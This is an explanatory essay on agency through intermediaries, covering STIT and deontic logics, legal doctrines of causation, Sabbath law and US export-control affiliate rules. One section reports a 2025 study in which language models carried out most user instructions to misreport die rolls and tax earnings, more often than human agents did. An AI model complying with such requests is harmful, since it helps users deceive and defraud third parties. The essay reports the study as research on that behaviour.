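Pörn's account of the operator explains the "no" at the end of the first row. As Carmo presents it, an agent brings about A if something the agent does makes A necessary and if, but for the agent's action, A might have been false. Suppose that Cara would have eaten the banana if Ana had left it in the bowl. Without Ana's action, Ben would not have eaten the banana, but Cara would have. So Ana brings it about that Ben eats the banana, but not that the banana is gone. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues had the same problem with the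 pharmacist who had a spare dose. The but-for condition can fail even when an agent acts directly. If Ana had eaten the banana herself while Cara was waiting for it, she would not, on this account, have brought it about that the banana was gone.

The host could separately forbid Ana from acting through Ben, with FE_a E_b A. But this prohibition covers only Ben, so the host needs another for Cara, and another in case Ana gets Ben to get Cara to eat the banana. If ten other people are in the house, the host needs 10 + 90 + 720 = 820 prohibitions to cover every chain through one, two or three different people, and more if another guest arrives late.

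### Whoever acts through another acts himself

One axiom could replace all those extra prohibitions:

E_a E_b A → E_a A

Norman and Reed (2009) recount in *A Logic of Delegation* that Chellas introduced the axiom as a version of the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means roughly that whoever acts through another has acted himself. The axiom lets us shorten a chain of any length one link at a time until only the first agent remains. If Ana makes Ben make Cara eat the banana, then Ana makes Cara eat it, and so Ana brings it about that the banana is gone. The host's single rule therefore covers everybody Ana might use, including the late guest.

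Norman and Reed accept the principle. They write S_x A for "agent x is responsible for achieving A", and they list S_x S_y A → S_x A among their axioms. It also follows from another of their axioms, by which an agent responsible for A ∧ B is responsible for A and responsible for B. The proof takes three steps:

1. S_y A implies A, by success. So S_y A is logically equivalent to S_y A ∧ A.
2. By equivalence, S_x S_y A therefore implies S_x(S_y A ∧ A).
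3. By the axiom on conjunctions, S_x(S_y A ∧ A) implies S_x A.

In the "brings it about" family, the combination principle runs only from the parts to the whole, so the third step fails. Norman and Reed's logic allows this step, but the same reasoning makes anyone who is responsible for anything responsible for every logical truth, and they leave out the avoidability principle. The result that a person is responsible for being rich or unhealthy also returns. A specifier who dislikes these results can keep the four usual principles and add only the acting-through axiom. In the model with Cara, this only means changing the last entry of the first row to "yes".

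Carmo does not include the axiom in his list. In his treatment of organisations, the rules of a particular institution determine when one agent's act "counts as" another's. When a company's president signs a document as president, this may count as the company's act under its statute, but the president's purchase of a Fiat for private use does not. Carmo also imagines a group of Mafia killers whose code counts a killing by one as a killing by all. The killers accept this, but it may not hold in the legal system. Chellas's axiom does not distinguish between roles or institutions in this way.

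Standard deontic logic has a rule that whatever follows from an obligatory statement is also obligatory. Since E_a E_b A implies E_b A, if a mother ought to bring it about that her son tidies his room, then the son ought to tidy it, whatever rules apply to him. Carmo calls this transfer of obligations clearly unacceptable and points to definitions of obligation that avoid it. But the host needs the same rule, as well as the acting-through axiom, to get from FE_a A to FE_a E_b A.

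Giving it up is less damaging than it sounds, because if Ana does make Ben eat the banana, the axiom still yields E_a A, which the host has forbidden. Anyone who checks what happened will find a violation, even though no separate prohibition on making Ben eat it can be derived.

### A separate operator for indirect action

The acting-through axiom removes the distinction between doing something and having someone else do it, which some rules depend on. A clinic might require its manager to have the patients vaccinated and forbid her to vaccinate anyone herself. If both rules use the same action operator and the axiom holds, the manager breaks the second rule whenever she follows the first by sending a nurse.

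Carmo handles this with two operators. D_a A means that a directly brought about A, while E_a A also covers effects that follow later, through some causal connection or an institution's rules. The clinic can then require E_a A and forbid D_a A. The formula E_a A ∧ ¬D_a A is true when a brought about A only indirectly.

Santos and Carmo (1996), in *Indirect Action, Influence and Responsibility*, had already proposed an operator for indirect action, which sums up a successful, goal-oriented activity among several agents as one statement about the agent who initiated it. If we write this operator as G, the host's rule becomes FG_a A. No intermediary appears in the formula, so the host does not have to know who might take the last step. We can still write E_b A to say that Ben ate the banana directly.

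Santos and Carmo designed the operator to describe responsibilities in organisations, where a manager may have to answer for a result without doing the work. They add a second operator, for influence, to describe how particular agents interact. An operator for goal-oriented activity suits a host who worries that Ana will exploit Ben. It fits less well if Ana takes the apple without thinking about the banana, and Ben then eats the banana because the apple is gone. To forbid that too, the host would need something closer to Sergot's unwitting agency.

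### Moments, histories and choices

In the logics discussed so far, E_a E_b A could be true, and the dispute was about what follows from it. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, which starts from an account of choice in time that leaves much less room for such statements to be true. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) sets out its models.

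Moments form a tree in which each moment has a single past and may have many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. At every moment, each agent's options divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups, called choice cells. An agent chooses one cell, which rules out the histories in its other cells but usually leaves more than one history possible.

Take a moment m and a history h through it. Then:

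- □A is true if A is true on every history through m. In that case A is *settled*.
- [a]A, "a sees to it that A", is true on h if A is true on every history in a's cell containing h.
- [a dstit]A, "a deliberatively sees to it that A", is true on h if [a]A is true there and A is not settled.

The plain version credits agents with everything that is settled, including logical truths. The deliberative version adds that things could have gone otherwise.

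STIT also assumes that agents are independent. For any selection of one cell per agent, at least one history must lie in all the selected cells. An agent's choice therefore cannot remove an option that another agent has at the same moment.

An example from Sergot shows how strict this picture is. Two agents stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If exactly one of them lifts its end, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks.

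| | b lifts | b keeps still |
|---|---|---|
| **a lifts** | vase safe | vase breaks |
| **a keeps still** | vase breaks | vase safe |

The rows are a's choice cells and the columns are b's. Independence means that all four combinations are possible. Suppose a lifts while b keeps still. Sergot asks whether a, b, both together or neither broke the vase. In STIT, a did not see to it that the vase broke, because a's row also contains an outcome in which the vase is safe. Neither did b, because b's column also contains such an outcome. Only the pair saw to it, since their two choices together leave a single outcome.

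### Why one agent cannot see to another's choice

Suppose that at moment m, on history h, agent a sees to it that b sees to it that A, or [a][b]A. It follows that A was already settled:

1. Let K be a's choice cell containing h. Since [a][b]A is true on h, [b]A is true on every history in K.
2. Take any history h′ through m, and let L be b's cell containing h′.
3. By independence, some history h″ lies in both K and L.
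4. Because h″ is in K, [b]A is true on it, so A is true on every history in b's cell there.
5. That cell is L, and L contains h′. So A is true on h′.

The history h′ could have been any history through m, so A is true on all of them. In the table, if a's lifting guaranteed that b saw to it that the vase broke, every cell in both columns would have to be a breakage, which means the vase would break whatever anybody did.

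The converse also holds, and Balbiani and colleagues use the equivalence □A ↔ [a][b]A to define "settled" in terms of agency when there are at least two agents. They also show that deciding whether a formula without temporal operators can be true is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for several, so no polynomial-time method can solve the multi-agent case.

With the deliberative operator, a nested statement can never be true, because it would imply both that A is settled (by the steps above) and that A is not settled (by the definition of b's action).

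Lorini and Sartor prove that Ana cannot guarantee Ben's deliberative action even if she acts before him. By the next moment, Ana has already chosen, and every history still open lies within her choice. If that choice guaranteed that Ben would deliberatively see to it that the banana was gone, the banana would be gone on every open history. But Ben's action is deliberative only if the banana survives on at least one of them. This argument relies not on independence but on another STIT principle, that agents cannot choose now between histories that divide only later.

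A host who uses the basic logic therefore cannot express the manoeuvre that the rule should forbid. Ana could never break a ban on deliberatively seeing to it that Ben deliberatively does something, because the logic makes that impossible. The plain rule, that Ana must not see to it that the banana is gone, does not help either. If she eats the apple, Ben can still choose the pear, so she has not seen to it that the banana is gone.

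Norman and Reed report that Belnap and Perloff cannot accept the acting-through axiom, because Chellas showed that a condition equivalent to independence makes S_x S_y A false whenever x and y are different agents. But a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, so the axiom would be useless rather than wrong. It was more useful in Chellas's own logic because, as Balbiani and colleagues note, his original operator did not require independence.

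STIT does better with instruments, because the loophole exists only when the intermediary could have done something else. Suppose Ben were a machine that took the banana whenever the apple was missing. It would have only one choice cell, so the banana would be lost in every history in which Ana ate the apple. Ana would see to that loss herself and so break the plain rule. The ward's delivery robot would be an instrument in this sense if it had no alternative to making its round.

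Carmo considers the impossibility of nested agency a drawback of Belnap's original theory, because it excludes at least some notions of direct control. Lorini and Sartor defend the impossibility. In their view, an agent brings about an outcome only if it might not have happened without the agent's action. If Ana made it inevitable that Ben would eat the banana, eating it would no longer be something he did. Lorini and Sartor keep this condition and look for a weaker relation between the two agents.

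### Changing what another agent prefers to do

Lorini and Sartor's solution leaves all of Ben's options open but lets Ana change which of them is rational. In their model, each agent has at least one rational choice at every moment, meaning a choice that fits the agent's preferences. They define influence as

[a infl b]A = [a stit] X [b rdstit]A

Here [a stit] is the plain "sees to it that" operator, and X means "at the next moment". The last part, [b rdstit]A, means that if b's choice is rational, b deliberatively sees to it that A. So Ana influences Ben to make A true if her choice guarantees that any rational choice he makes at the next moment will make A true, while he can still do otherwise.

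She can bring this about by adding or removing an option, or by changing the payoffs through a reward or a threat. The definition draws on G. E. Moore's view of free will, on which people could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. Ben's action can be voluntary in this sense even when somebody has arranged for him to prefer it.

In the fruit example, Ben prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. Ana eats first.

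| Ana eats | Left for Ben | Ben's rational choice | Banana afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| the apple | banana, pear | banana | gone, eaten by Ben |
| the banana | apple, pear | apple | gone, eaten by Ana |
| the pear | apple, banana | apple | still there |

If Ana eats the apple, every history in her choice leads to a moment when Ben can choose between the banana and the pear. Only the banana is rational for him, and eating it makes A true. He could still eat the pear, so A is not settled. All the conditions hold, so Ana has influenced Ben to make the banana disappear.

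Lorini and Sartor also define strong influence, which requires that a had another option under which b's rational choice would not have produced A. Ana's influence is strong, because Ben would have preferred the apple if she had eaten the pear.

The host can now add a rule that Ana must not influence any other agent to make the banana disappear. Under both rules, the pear is the only fruit Ana may eat. The new rule would not cover a longer chain, in which Ana influences Ben to influence Cara, because Cara acts one moment later. The host would have to nest the operator to forbid that.

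Influence need not succeed, so it does not satisfy the success principle of the "brings it about" operator. If Ben acts against his preferences and eats the pear, Ana has still influenced him to eat the banana, because the definition concerns only what his rational choices would do. A host who cares only about lost bananas could forbid influence when a banana is also lost.

In *Influence and Responsibility* (2015), Lorini and Sartor use the operator to define influence-based responsibility, which an agent has when it causes another agent to commit a primary violation. They present this as the core of indirect, secondary or accomplice responsibility in legal systems.

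If the host forbids both Ana and Ben from eating the banana, Ben commits the primary violation by eating it, and Ana is responsible for having influenced him. But if the rule mentions only Ana, Ben is an unlisted intermediary and violates nothing. Ana then has no influence-based responsibility, because there is no primary violation for her to cause. To close this loophole, the host must either bind Ben as well or forbid the influence itself, as the rule against influencing any other agent does.

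*The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (2021), by the same two authors, defines causal and normative responsibility for the actions of others, and its cases include artificial agents.

### What the remedy assumes about Ben

The verdict on Ana depends on Ben's preferences. If he preferred pears to bananas, she could eat the apple without influencing him to eat the banana. The host has to know those preferences or at least assume them in the model. The logic does not derive rational choices from preferences over outcomes, so whoever builds the model has to mark each choice as rational or not. Lorini and Sartor leave that connection for later work.

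The definition also requires every rational choice to produce the result. If Ben likes bananas and pears equally, either choice is rational, so under this definition Ana does not influence him to eat the banana by taking the apple. She has still made him much more likely to eat it, and she could do the same with one guest after another until somebody took the banana. A rule based on influence therefore misses cases where the intermediary's behaviour is uncertain, and it would need some measure of probability to cover them.

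On the other hand, the rule can forbid innocent acts. Ana may like apples and know nothing of Ben's tastes, but the formula does not represent what she knows or intends. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds knowledge, belief, obligation and intention to STIT to distinguish several modes of responsibility. With such additions, the host could limit the rule to cases where Ana uses Ben knowingly.

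An instrument, such as a machine with no alternative, never acts deliberatively, so nobody can influence it in Lorini and Sartor's sense. The host therefore has to keep the ordinary rule that Ana must not see to the loss of the banana, which covers the machine, and add the rule about influence to cover Ben.

### Responsibility without preferences

Norman and Reed's logic makes no assumptions about what Ben prefers. It distinguishes performing an action from being responsible for it. If α is the eating of the banana, then α^a means that Ana eats it, while α by itself means that somebody does. T_a means that Ana is responsible for an action's taking place. Three combinations matter to the host:

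| Formula | Meaning | Norman and Reed's term |
|---|---|---|
| T_a ¬α^a | Ana is responsible for not eating the banana herself | forbearance |
| T_a ¬α | Ana is responsible for nobody's eating it | interdiction |
| T_a α | Ana is responsible for the eating, whoever does it | assurance |

The rule "Ana must not eat the banana" requires only forbearance. Requiring interdiction would also cover Ben, but Ana would then have to guard the banana against everybody. The host can instead forbid assurance by adding a deontic operator to get FT_a α. Ana must then not be responsible for the banana being eaten, whether she or Ben eats it, but she need not stop Ben if he decides to eat it on his own initiative.

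Norman and Reed distinguish assurance from merely failing to prevent something. In one of their examples, a girl named Autumn Jane makes sure that she is not responsible for stopping anyone from throwing a mud pie at her, but it does not follow that she is responsible for the throwing. They do hold, by the acting-through principle, that if Ana is responsible for Ben being responsible for α, she is also responsible for α.

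So FT_a α states the host's rule without mentioning an intermediary, but applying the rule is harder. A model in this logic specifies which results and actions each agent is responsible for in each state. The formulas don't determine whether eating the apple made Ana responsible for what Ben did next, whereas under Lorini and Sartor's definition this can be determined from the options and the preferences.

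The two approaches also differ once time is involved. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward. The patient goes home and murders his family, which he could do only if he was at home. Their logic makes the consultant responsible for the possibility that the family would later be murdered. They reject a stronger axiom, under which the consultant might later be responsible for the murder itself. They associate the first kind of responsibility with negligence and the second with graver charges, and they argue that legal systems do not generally accept the stronger axiom.

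Under Lorini and Sartor's definition, the consultant influenced the patient to commit the murder only if every rational choice open to the patient at home led to it. If the patient preferred to do anything else, the consultant did not influence him, even though the consultant's decision gave him the opportunity to kill.

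## When should an intermediary's act count as the principal's own?

A logic such as Norman and Reed's can record whether the consultant is responsible for the murder, but somebody has to decide whether he is. Lawyers and moral philosophers have four main answers. An intermediary's act may count as the principal's own always, only when the intermediary is innocent or coerced, only when the principal intended or foresaw the result, or always unless the intermediary acts freely and knows what is going on.

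Two cases on the hospital ward help to compare them. Suppose the managers also have a rule for staff, "orderlies must not give patients sedatives", and Ines, an orderly, wants a noisy patient to sleep. In one case, she asks Paul, a porter, to give the patient a sedative. Paul knows what it is, no rule about sedatives applies to him, and he is happy to help. In the other, she labels the sedative and puts it on the delivery robot's tray. The robot takes it to the patient on its noon round, following a standing instruction from the managers.

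### Whoever acts through another

Chellas made an axiom of the maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Under this maxim, Ines gives the sedative both times. The argument for it is that nobody should be able to escape a rule by finding a helper.

The law comes closest to this when it holds employers liable for their employees' torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two main ways to become legally responsible for an outcome, which are to contribute to causing it or to "bear the risk" of what somebody else causes. An employer can bear that risk without having contributed anything, and the owner of an animal or a machine may be in the same position.

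This works well for deciding who pays compensation, but badly for deciding who is to blame. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes Joel Feinberg's view that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Feinberg uses "guilt" to mean fault, and one person's fault cannot rest on another person's bad attitudes. If Paul worked for Ines and drugged patients behind her back, she might owe them compensation, but Paul would be at fault.

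### Innocent agents and accomplices

Criminal courts apply a stricter test. They treat an intermediary's act as the principal's own when the intermediary is an "innocent agent", someone whose own agency the principal has bypassed. In the encyclopedia entry's example, based on a leading English case, a government department takes young offenders to the seaside and they vandalise some yachts. A criminal court would hold the department directly responsible only if it had, say, drugged or hypnotised the offenders, or tricked them into thinking they were supposed to wreck the yachts.

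The argument for this answer is that a deceived or drugged person makes no guilty choice, so the only guilty choice is the principal's. The same applies to mechanisms. Someone who kills with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when the victim disturbs it, kills directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. The delivery robot would presumably count as a mechanism too. Paul is not an innocent agent, because he knows what he is doing and could refuse.

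When the intermediary is willing, criminal law treats the person behind them as an accomplice, which is a separate category. If one person pays another to commit a murder, the killer is the perpetrator and the payer is an accomplice, even if the payer runs the gang and is more culpable. (Criminal lawyers call the perpetrator the "principal", the opposite of the word's meaning here.) An accomplice's responsibility derives from the perpetrator's, so Ines can't be responsible as an accomplice in the ward example, because Paul breaks no rule. Lorini and Sartor's influence-based responsibility has the same gap.

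### Free and informed intervention

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose 1959 book is also called *Causation in the Law*, gave the best-known account of why willing intermediaries are different. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally relieves the first of responsibility for what follows. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act). Glanville Williams later defended the same idea as the "autonomy doctrine".

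One argument for it is that either Paul's own will controls his act or somebody else's does, and if his own does, the act belongs to him alone. Another is based on how people explain events. Hart and Honoré observed that when people ask what caused something, they want to know what departed from the normal course of events. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody names oxygen as the cause unless the room was supposed to be free of it. People also tend to trace events back only as far as the first new and independent cause, and a free choice is a natural place to stop. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that recent experimental psychology supports both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, abnormality and choice. That is evidence about how people judge causes, but a court could still have reason to judge differently.

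The House of Lords endorsed the doctrine in *Kennedy (No 2)*, holding that a drug user's informed decision to inject himself meant the defendant had not caused the injection. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, points out how odd it is to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice. She also finds that courts often ignore the doctrine when it would give the wrong answer. In *Blaue*, the victim refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, after careful thought, and the court still held the attacker responsible for the death.

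In *Wallace*, a more recent case, the defendant poured acid over her former lover as he slept. He spent months in a coma and woke to constant pain. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and died by lethal injection. The trial judge held that there was no murder case to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether suicide had been a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack. The jury convicted the defendant only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

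Both the victim's choice and the doctors' choices were deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's formula seems to clear the defendant of the death. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the chain of causation was unbroken. She draws on Feinberg, who argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act. How far the act still belongs to the first person depends partly on how strong a push the second needed. If a slight nudge is enough, the act mostly reflects the second person's own character, but it took the ruin of his life to make this victim want to die.

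### What the principal intended

Feinberg's test of the strong push would excuse Ines, since Paul needed only to be asked. Du Bois-Pedain adds that an easy push does not excuse somebody who knowingly exploits another person's inclinations. Her example is *Field*, in which the defendant had secretly drugged a man for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and then encouraged him to drink himself to death. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the victim's drinking was not an informed choice because he did not know that the defendant wanted to kill him. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the victim knew he was drinking whisky. In her view, the deciding factor was the defendant's intention.

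Her reason rests on the purpose of the foreseeability test. If people could not have foreseen a harm, it gave them no reason to hold back, so it would be unfair to make them answer for it. Someone who is trying to cause the harm already has a reason to stop, however unlikely the route. The argument does not extend to a nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, because he has only made a wish. It also works only if causing the outcome is itself an offence, since otherwise the law gives no reason against it.

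That condition matters on the ward because the managers forbade orderlies to *give* sedatives, but not to cause a patient to get one. Ines can therefore intend the outcome without intending anything the rule forbids.

### Blomberg's two killings

Blomberg's argument that intention matters does not rely on the law. He compares two ways a man called Stringer could bring about the death of a man called Mouzone.

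- In *Lone Killer*, Stringer aims a gun at Mouzone and pulls the trigger, knowing that there is an 80 per cent chance of killing him.
- In *Testimony*, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of a violent man called Omar, who thinks that the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth so that Omar will kill Mouzone, again with an 80 per cent chance of success. Omar could resist the urge for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

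Blomberg's claim is that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases. The argument has three steps:

1. Stringer directly controls only a small movement, of his finger in one case and of his lips and tongue in the other. He is responsible for it if he makes it freely, knows what he is doing and why it matters morally, is capable of moral feeling, and has not had his motives implanted by manipulation.
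2. He is to blame for the movement because it is wrong and shows ill will. It does so in both cases, because he makes it in order to have Mouzone killed.
3. If people are to blame for an act because they intended and foresaw that it would lead to a certain outcome, and it does so in roughly the way they foresaw, they are also to blame for the outcome and for bringing it about.

After step 2, Stringer has no control over what happens in either case. A bird might fly into the path of the bullet, and Omar might change his mind. People who think nobody can be to blame for matters of luck will reject step 3, but they must then also deny that the lone gunman is to blame for the death, even if he is to blame for the shot. Blomberg addresses the argument to those who accept that luck can affect what people are to blame for.

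Blomberg does not dispute Feinberg's view that one person cannot inherit another's guilt, but he holds that a person's own fault can extend to someone else's act. Stringer and Omar are each to blame because of their own intentions. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer is not to blame for the brutality.

One objection is that nothing can cause a free act. Blomberg replies with an example in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills, but if he does nothing, Stringer is still a cause of the death. Another objection is that the route through Omar is fragile, since he might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg thinks that foresight matters rather than fragility, because someone clever enough to predict an intricate chain of events can use it to kill. This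 seems right for Stringer, who knows Omar well. It helps less with principals who act without a clear idea of what their helpers will do. Blomberg suggests that they can be to blame for recklessness or negligence, but only partly.

The autonomy doctrine is harder to overturn. According to Blomberg, Stringer would go free in *Testimony* under every legal system he knows of. If Stringer had lied to Omar and framed an innocent Mouzone, an American court could convict him of instigating murder, and a German court could convict him as "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". Yet Stringer could predict Omar's reaction equally well in both cases. Omar may be less to blame if somebody has lied to him, but that does not make Stringer more to blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity divided between them.

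Blomberg concedes that the doctrine may still be good legal policy, because a court judges from outside, after the fact, and can seldom be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw, whereas threats, lies and orders leave evidence. He also concedes that Stringer may not have "killed" Mouzone in *Testimony*, if the word excludes acting through a free agent. Stringer could then be fully to blame for the killing without having broken the rule "do not kill".

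### The willing porter and the noon round

The four answers treat Ines's two routes as follows, assuming that she knows about the noon round.

| When the act counts as the principal's own | Paul gives the drug | The robot delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| always | counts | counts |
| only if the intermediary is innocent or coerced | does not count | counts |
| only if the principal intended or foresaw the result | counts | counts |
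| unless a free and informed act intervenes | does not count | counts |

The innocent-agent test and the autonomy doctrine give the same result in both cases. They can give different results for people in between, such as an addict who has not been deceived or coerced but is hardly free.

On Blomberg's argument, Ines is as much to blame for Paul's act as if she had given the drug herself, provided she expected him to agree. Feinberg's principle allows this because the bad intention is her own. With the robot, there is no second person to share the blame. The managers wrote the standing instruction to get meals and supplies delivered, so they are at most careless. If Ines had never heard of the noon round and had only put the drug down on the nearest tray, the delivery would not count as hers under the intention test. No one could blame her for the robot's run under Feinberg's principle, although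 the hospital might still have to compensate the patient.

### Asking a non-Jew to work on the Sabbath

Jewish law has dealt with this problem for about two thousand years. The commandment in Exodus 20 forbids work on the Sabbath and lists those who must rest: the householder, his son and daughter, his male and female servants, his livestock and the stranger within his gates. A non-Jewish neighbour is not on the list. The Mishnah, a law code from about 200 CE, states that if a non-Jew comes to put out a fire on the Sabbath, Jews should not tell him to put it out or tell him not to, because they are not responsible for whether he rests.

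The Talmud, the later compilation of rabbinic debate, has a general law of agency. A person's agent is like the person himself, so a man can marry or divorce through an agent. But the rabbis did not use this law to attribute a non-Jew's Sabbath work to the Jew who asked for it. They held that a non-Jew cannot be an agent in this technical sense, and also that "there is no agency for wrongdoing". The Talmud explains the second principle by asking whose words one should obey when a master's conflict with a pupil's. God is the master and the sender is the pupil, so the agent should have refused. If a man sends somebody to commit murder, the killer is therefore liable and the sender exempt, although the Talmud also records Shammai's view that the sender is liable. The principle has exceptions, including the misuse of property dedicated to the Temple.

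Two rabbis in the Talmud disagreed about how far the principle goes. The question arose because a courtyard can acquire property for its owner, including stolen property. Ravina thought the sender escapes liability only if the prohibition also binds the agent, and Rav Sama thought the sender escapes only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard isn't bound by the prohibition and can't refuse, so its owner is liable on both views. The same would be true of the delivery robot. But Paul is free to refuse and no rule binds him, so Ines would be liable under Ravina's test but not under Rav Sama's, which leaves open the loophole that an unlisted intermediary creates.

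The rabbis added a separate rule that a Jew may not ask a non-Jew to do work on the Sabbath. According to the *Mishneh Torah*, Maimonides's twelfth-century code, the rule applies even if the Jew asks before the Sabbath and does not need the result until after it. Maimonides explains that people would otherwise take the Sabbath lightly and end up doing the work themselves. The rule binds the person who asks, so nobody has to decide whose act the work is. The rabbis also restricted benefiting from a non-Jew's work. Under the Mishnah, a Jew may use the light of a lamp that a non-Jew lit for himself, but not one he lit for the Jew.

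A Jew may still ask a non-Jew to do what a sick person needs on the Sabbath, even when there is no danger to life. When there is danger, Jews do the work themselves. For a religious duty or a pressing need, a Jew may ask a non-Jew to do things that only rabbinic law forbids. A non-Jewish contractor who is paid by the job may also choose to work on the Sabbath, as long as passers-by would not think a Jew had ordered the work.

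The rabbis were more lenient about tools. In the Mishnah, the school of Shammai forbids setting a net on Friday unless it makes its catch before the Sabbath begins, and the school of Hillel, whose view prevailed, permits it. So a Jew may leave a net to work through the Sabbath but may not leave a non-Jew with orders to do the same. This distinction made sense when tools could do little by themselves. In the twentieth century, Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority in New York, objected to most uses of electric timers because people could run a factory on the Sabbath with enough of them.

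### Do people cheat more through a machine?

The rabbis expected an agent to refuse a wrongful request. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how often people make such requests of machines and whether the machines refuse. In their main task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

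In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. In the second, which had 801 participants, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results closely matched those of the first study.

| How the participant acted | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
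| reported the rolls in person | every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| wrote a rule for each possible roll | every rule matched the roll | about 75% |
| chose one of three sets of training examples | the set with accurate reports | about 50% |
| set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | the "maximize accuracy" setting | about 15% |

Honesty fell furthest when participants did not have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues had predicted this for the training examples and the dial, reasoning that vague instructions let people avoid the moral cost of asking outright for a lie. They had not expected the drop in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules. Delegation was compulsory in the first study, so the drop cannot be due to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

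The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have scored as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more than they asked other people to, if at all. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. A fourth study used a tax task, in which participants reported their earnings and 35 per cent of the reported sum went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and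 human agents 85 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. They were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not hold for later models.

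Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. Scientific American reported that a general reminder about fairness and integrity had only a negligible to moderate effect. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. But someone would have to write such a ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to include it.

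A principal can pick an agent known to cheat without giving any instruction, so a ban on asking, like the rabbis', would not cover this case. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment with human agents in which principals tended to choose those who would give away the least money. Its own results show that delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative, in a game where a group has to contribute to avoid a shared loss.

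## What happens when the law lists the restricted parties by name?

A principal who owns an intermediary hardly needs to ask it for anything. A company's directors can set up a subsidiary, choose its managers and let it buy goods that nobody may sell to the parent. United States export controls illustrate this problem because one of their main measures against a foreign company is to list it by name.

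### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List. The list dates from 1997 and at first dealt only with nuclear proliferation. It now names companies and other bodies that officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to change or remove one. A notice of 30 September 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, sets out these rules.

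A listing requires exporters, and people who send American goods from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country, to get a licence when a listed company is a party to the deal. The list therefore identifies the recipients the rule covers, but it does not forbid those companies to do anything. Each entry also states which goods need a licence and how the Bureau will treat applications. For some companies the Bureau decides case by case, and for others it starts from a presumption of refusal.

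### Legally distinct subsidiaries

Until September 2025, the Bureau applied a "legally distinct" standard. A branch is part of the company that runs it, so a listing covered a branch in the same country even if it traded under another name. A subsidiary is a separate company, so a listing did not cover it, even if the listed company owned all its shares, unless the Bureau listed it too. Exporters could also generally sell to a listed Chinese company's sales office in another country, such as Malaysia, without the licence they needed to sell to its headquarters.

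Suppose the Bureau has listed a fictional company, Alder, but not Cedar, which Alder wholly owns. Cedar orders a machine tool from an American exporter. If Cedar installs the tool in its own factory, that is avoidance, because nobody has broken the rule but Alder still owns the factory through Cedar and takes its profits. If Cedar is really buying the tool for Alder, the exporter receives the same order but needs a licence, and selling without one is a violation.

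The Bureau said it was worried that listed companies could set up new ones to deceive exporters. It also complained about its workload, because it had frequently published extra rules to add affiliates by name, and each new company that a listed firm created might require another. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) states that some companies formed affiliates so that they could trade without using a listed name. That supports the Bureau's account of the problem, but it does not show how much trade went through such companies.

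### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, the Bureau introduced the Affiliates Rule. It extends a listing to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together hold 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the list doesn't name that company. The Bureau applied the same test to a separate list of military end users and to people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions.

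The rule also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that it already covers, so an exporter may have to apply it several times. If all the companies are foreign, the steps are:

1. Put every listed company in a set, C.
2. For each company X outside C, add up the percentages of X that members of C own. If the total is at least 50, add X to C.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more companies qualify.

If s(Y, X) is the percentage of X that Y owns, then X joins C when

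Σ s(Y, X) ≥ 50, summing over every Y in C

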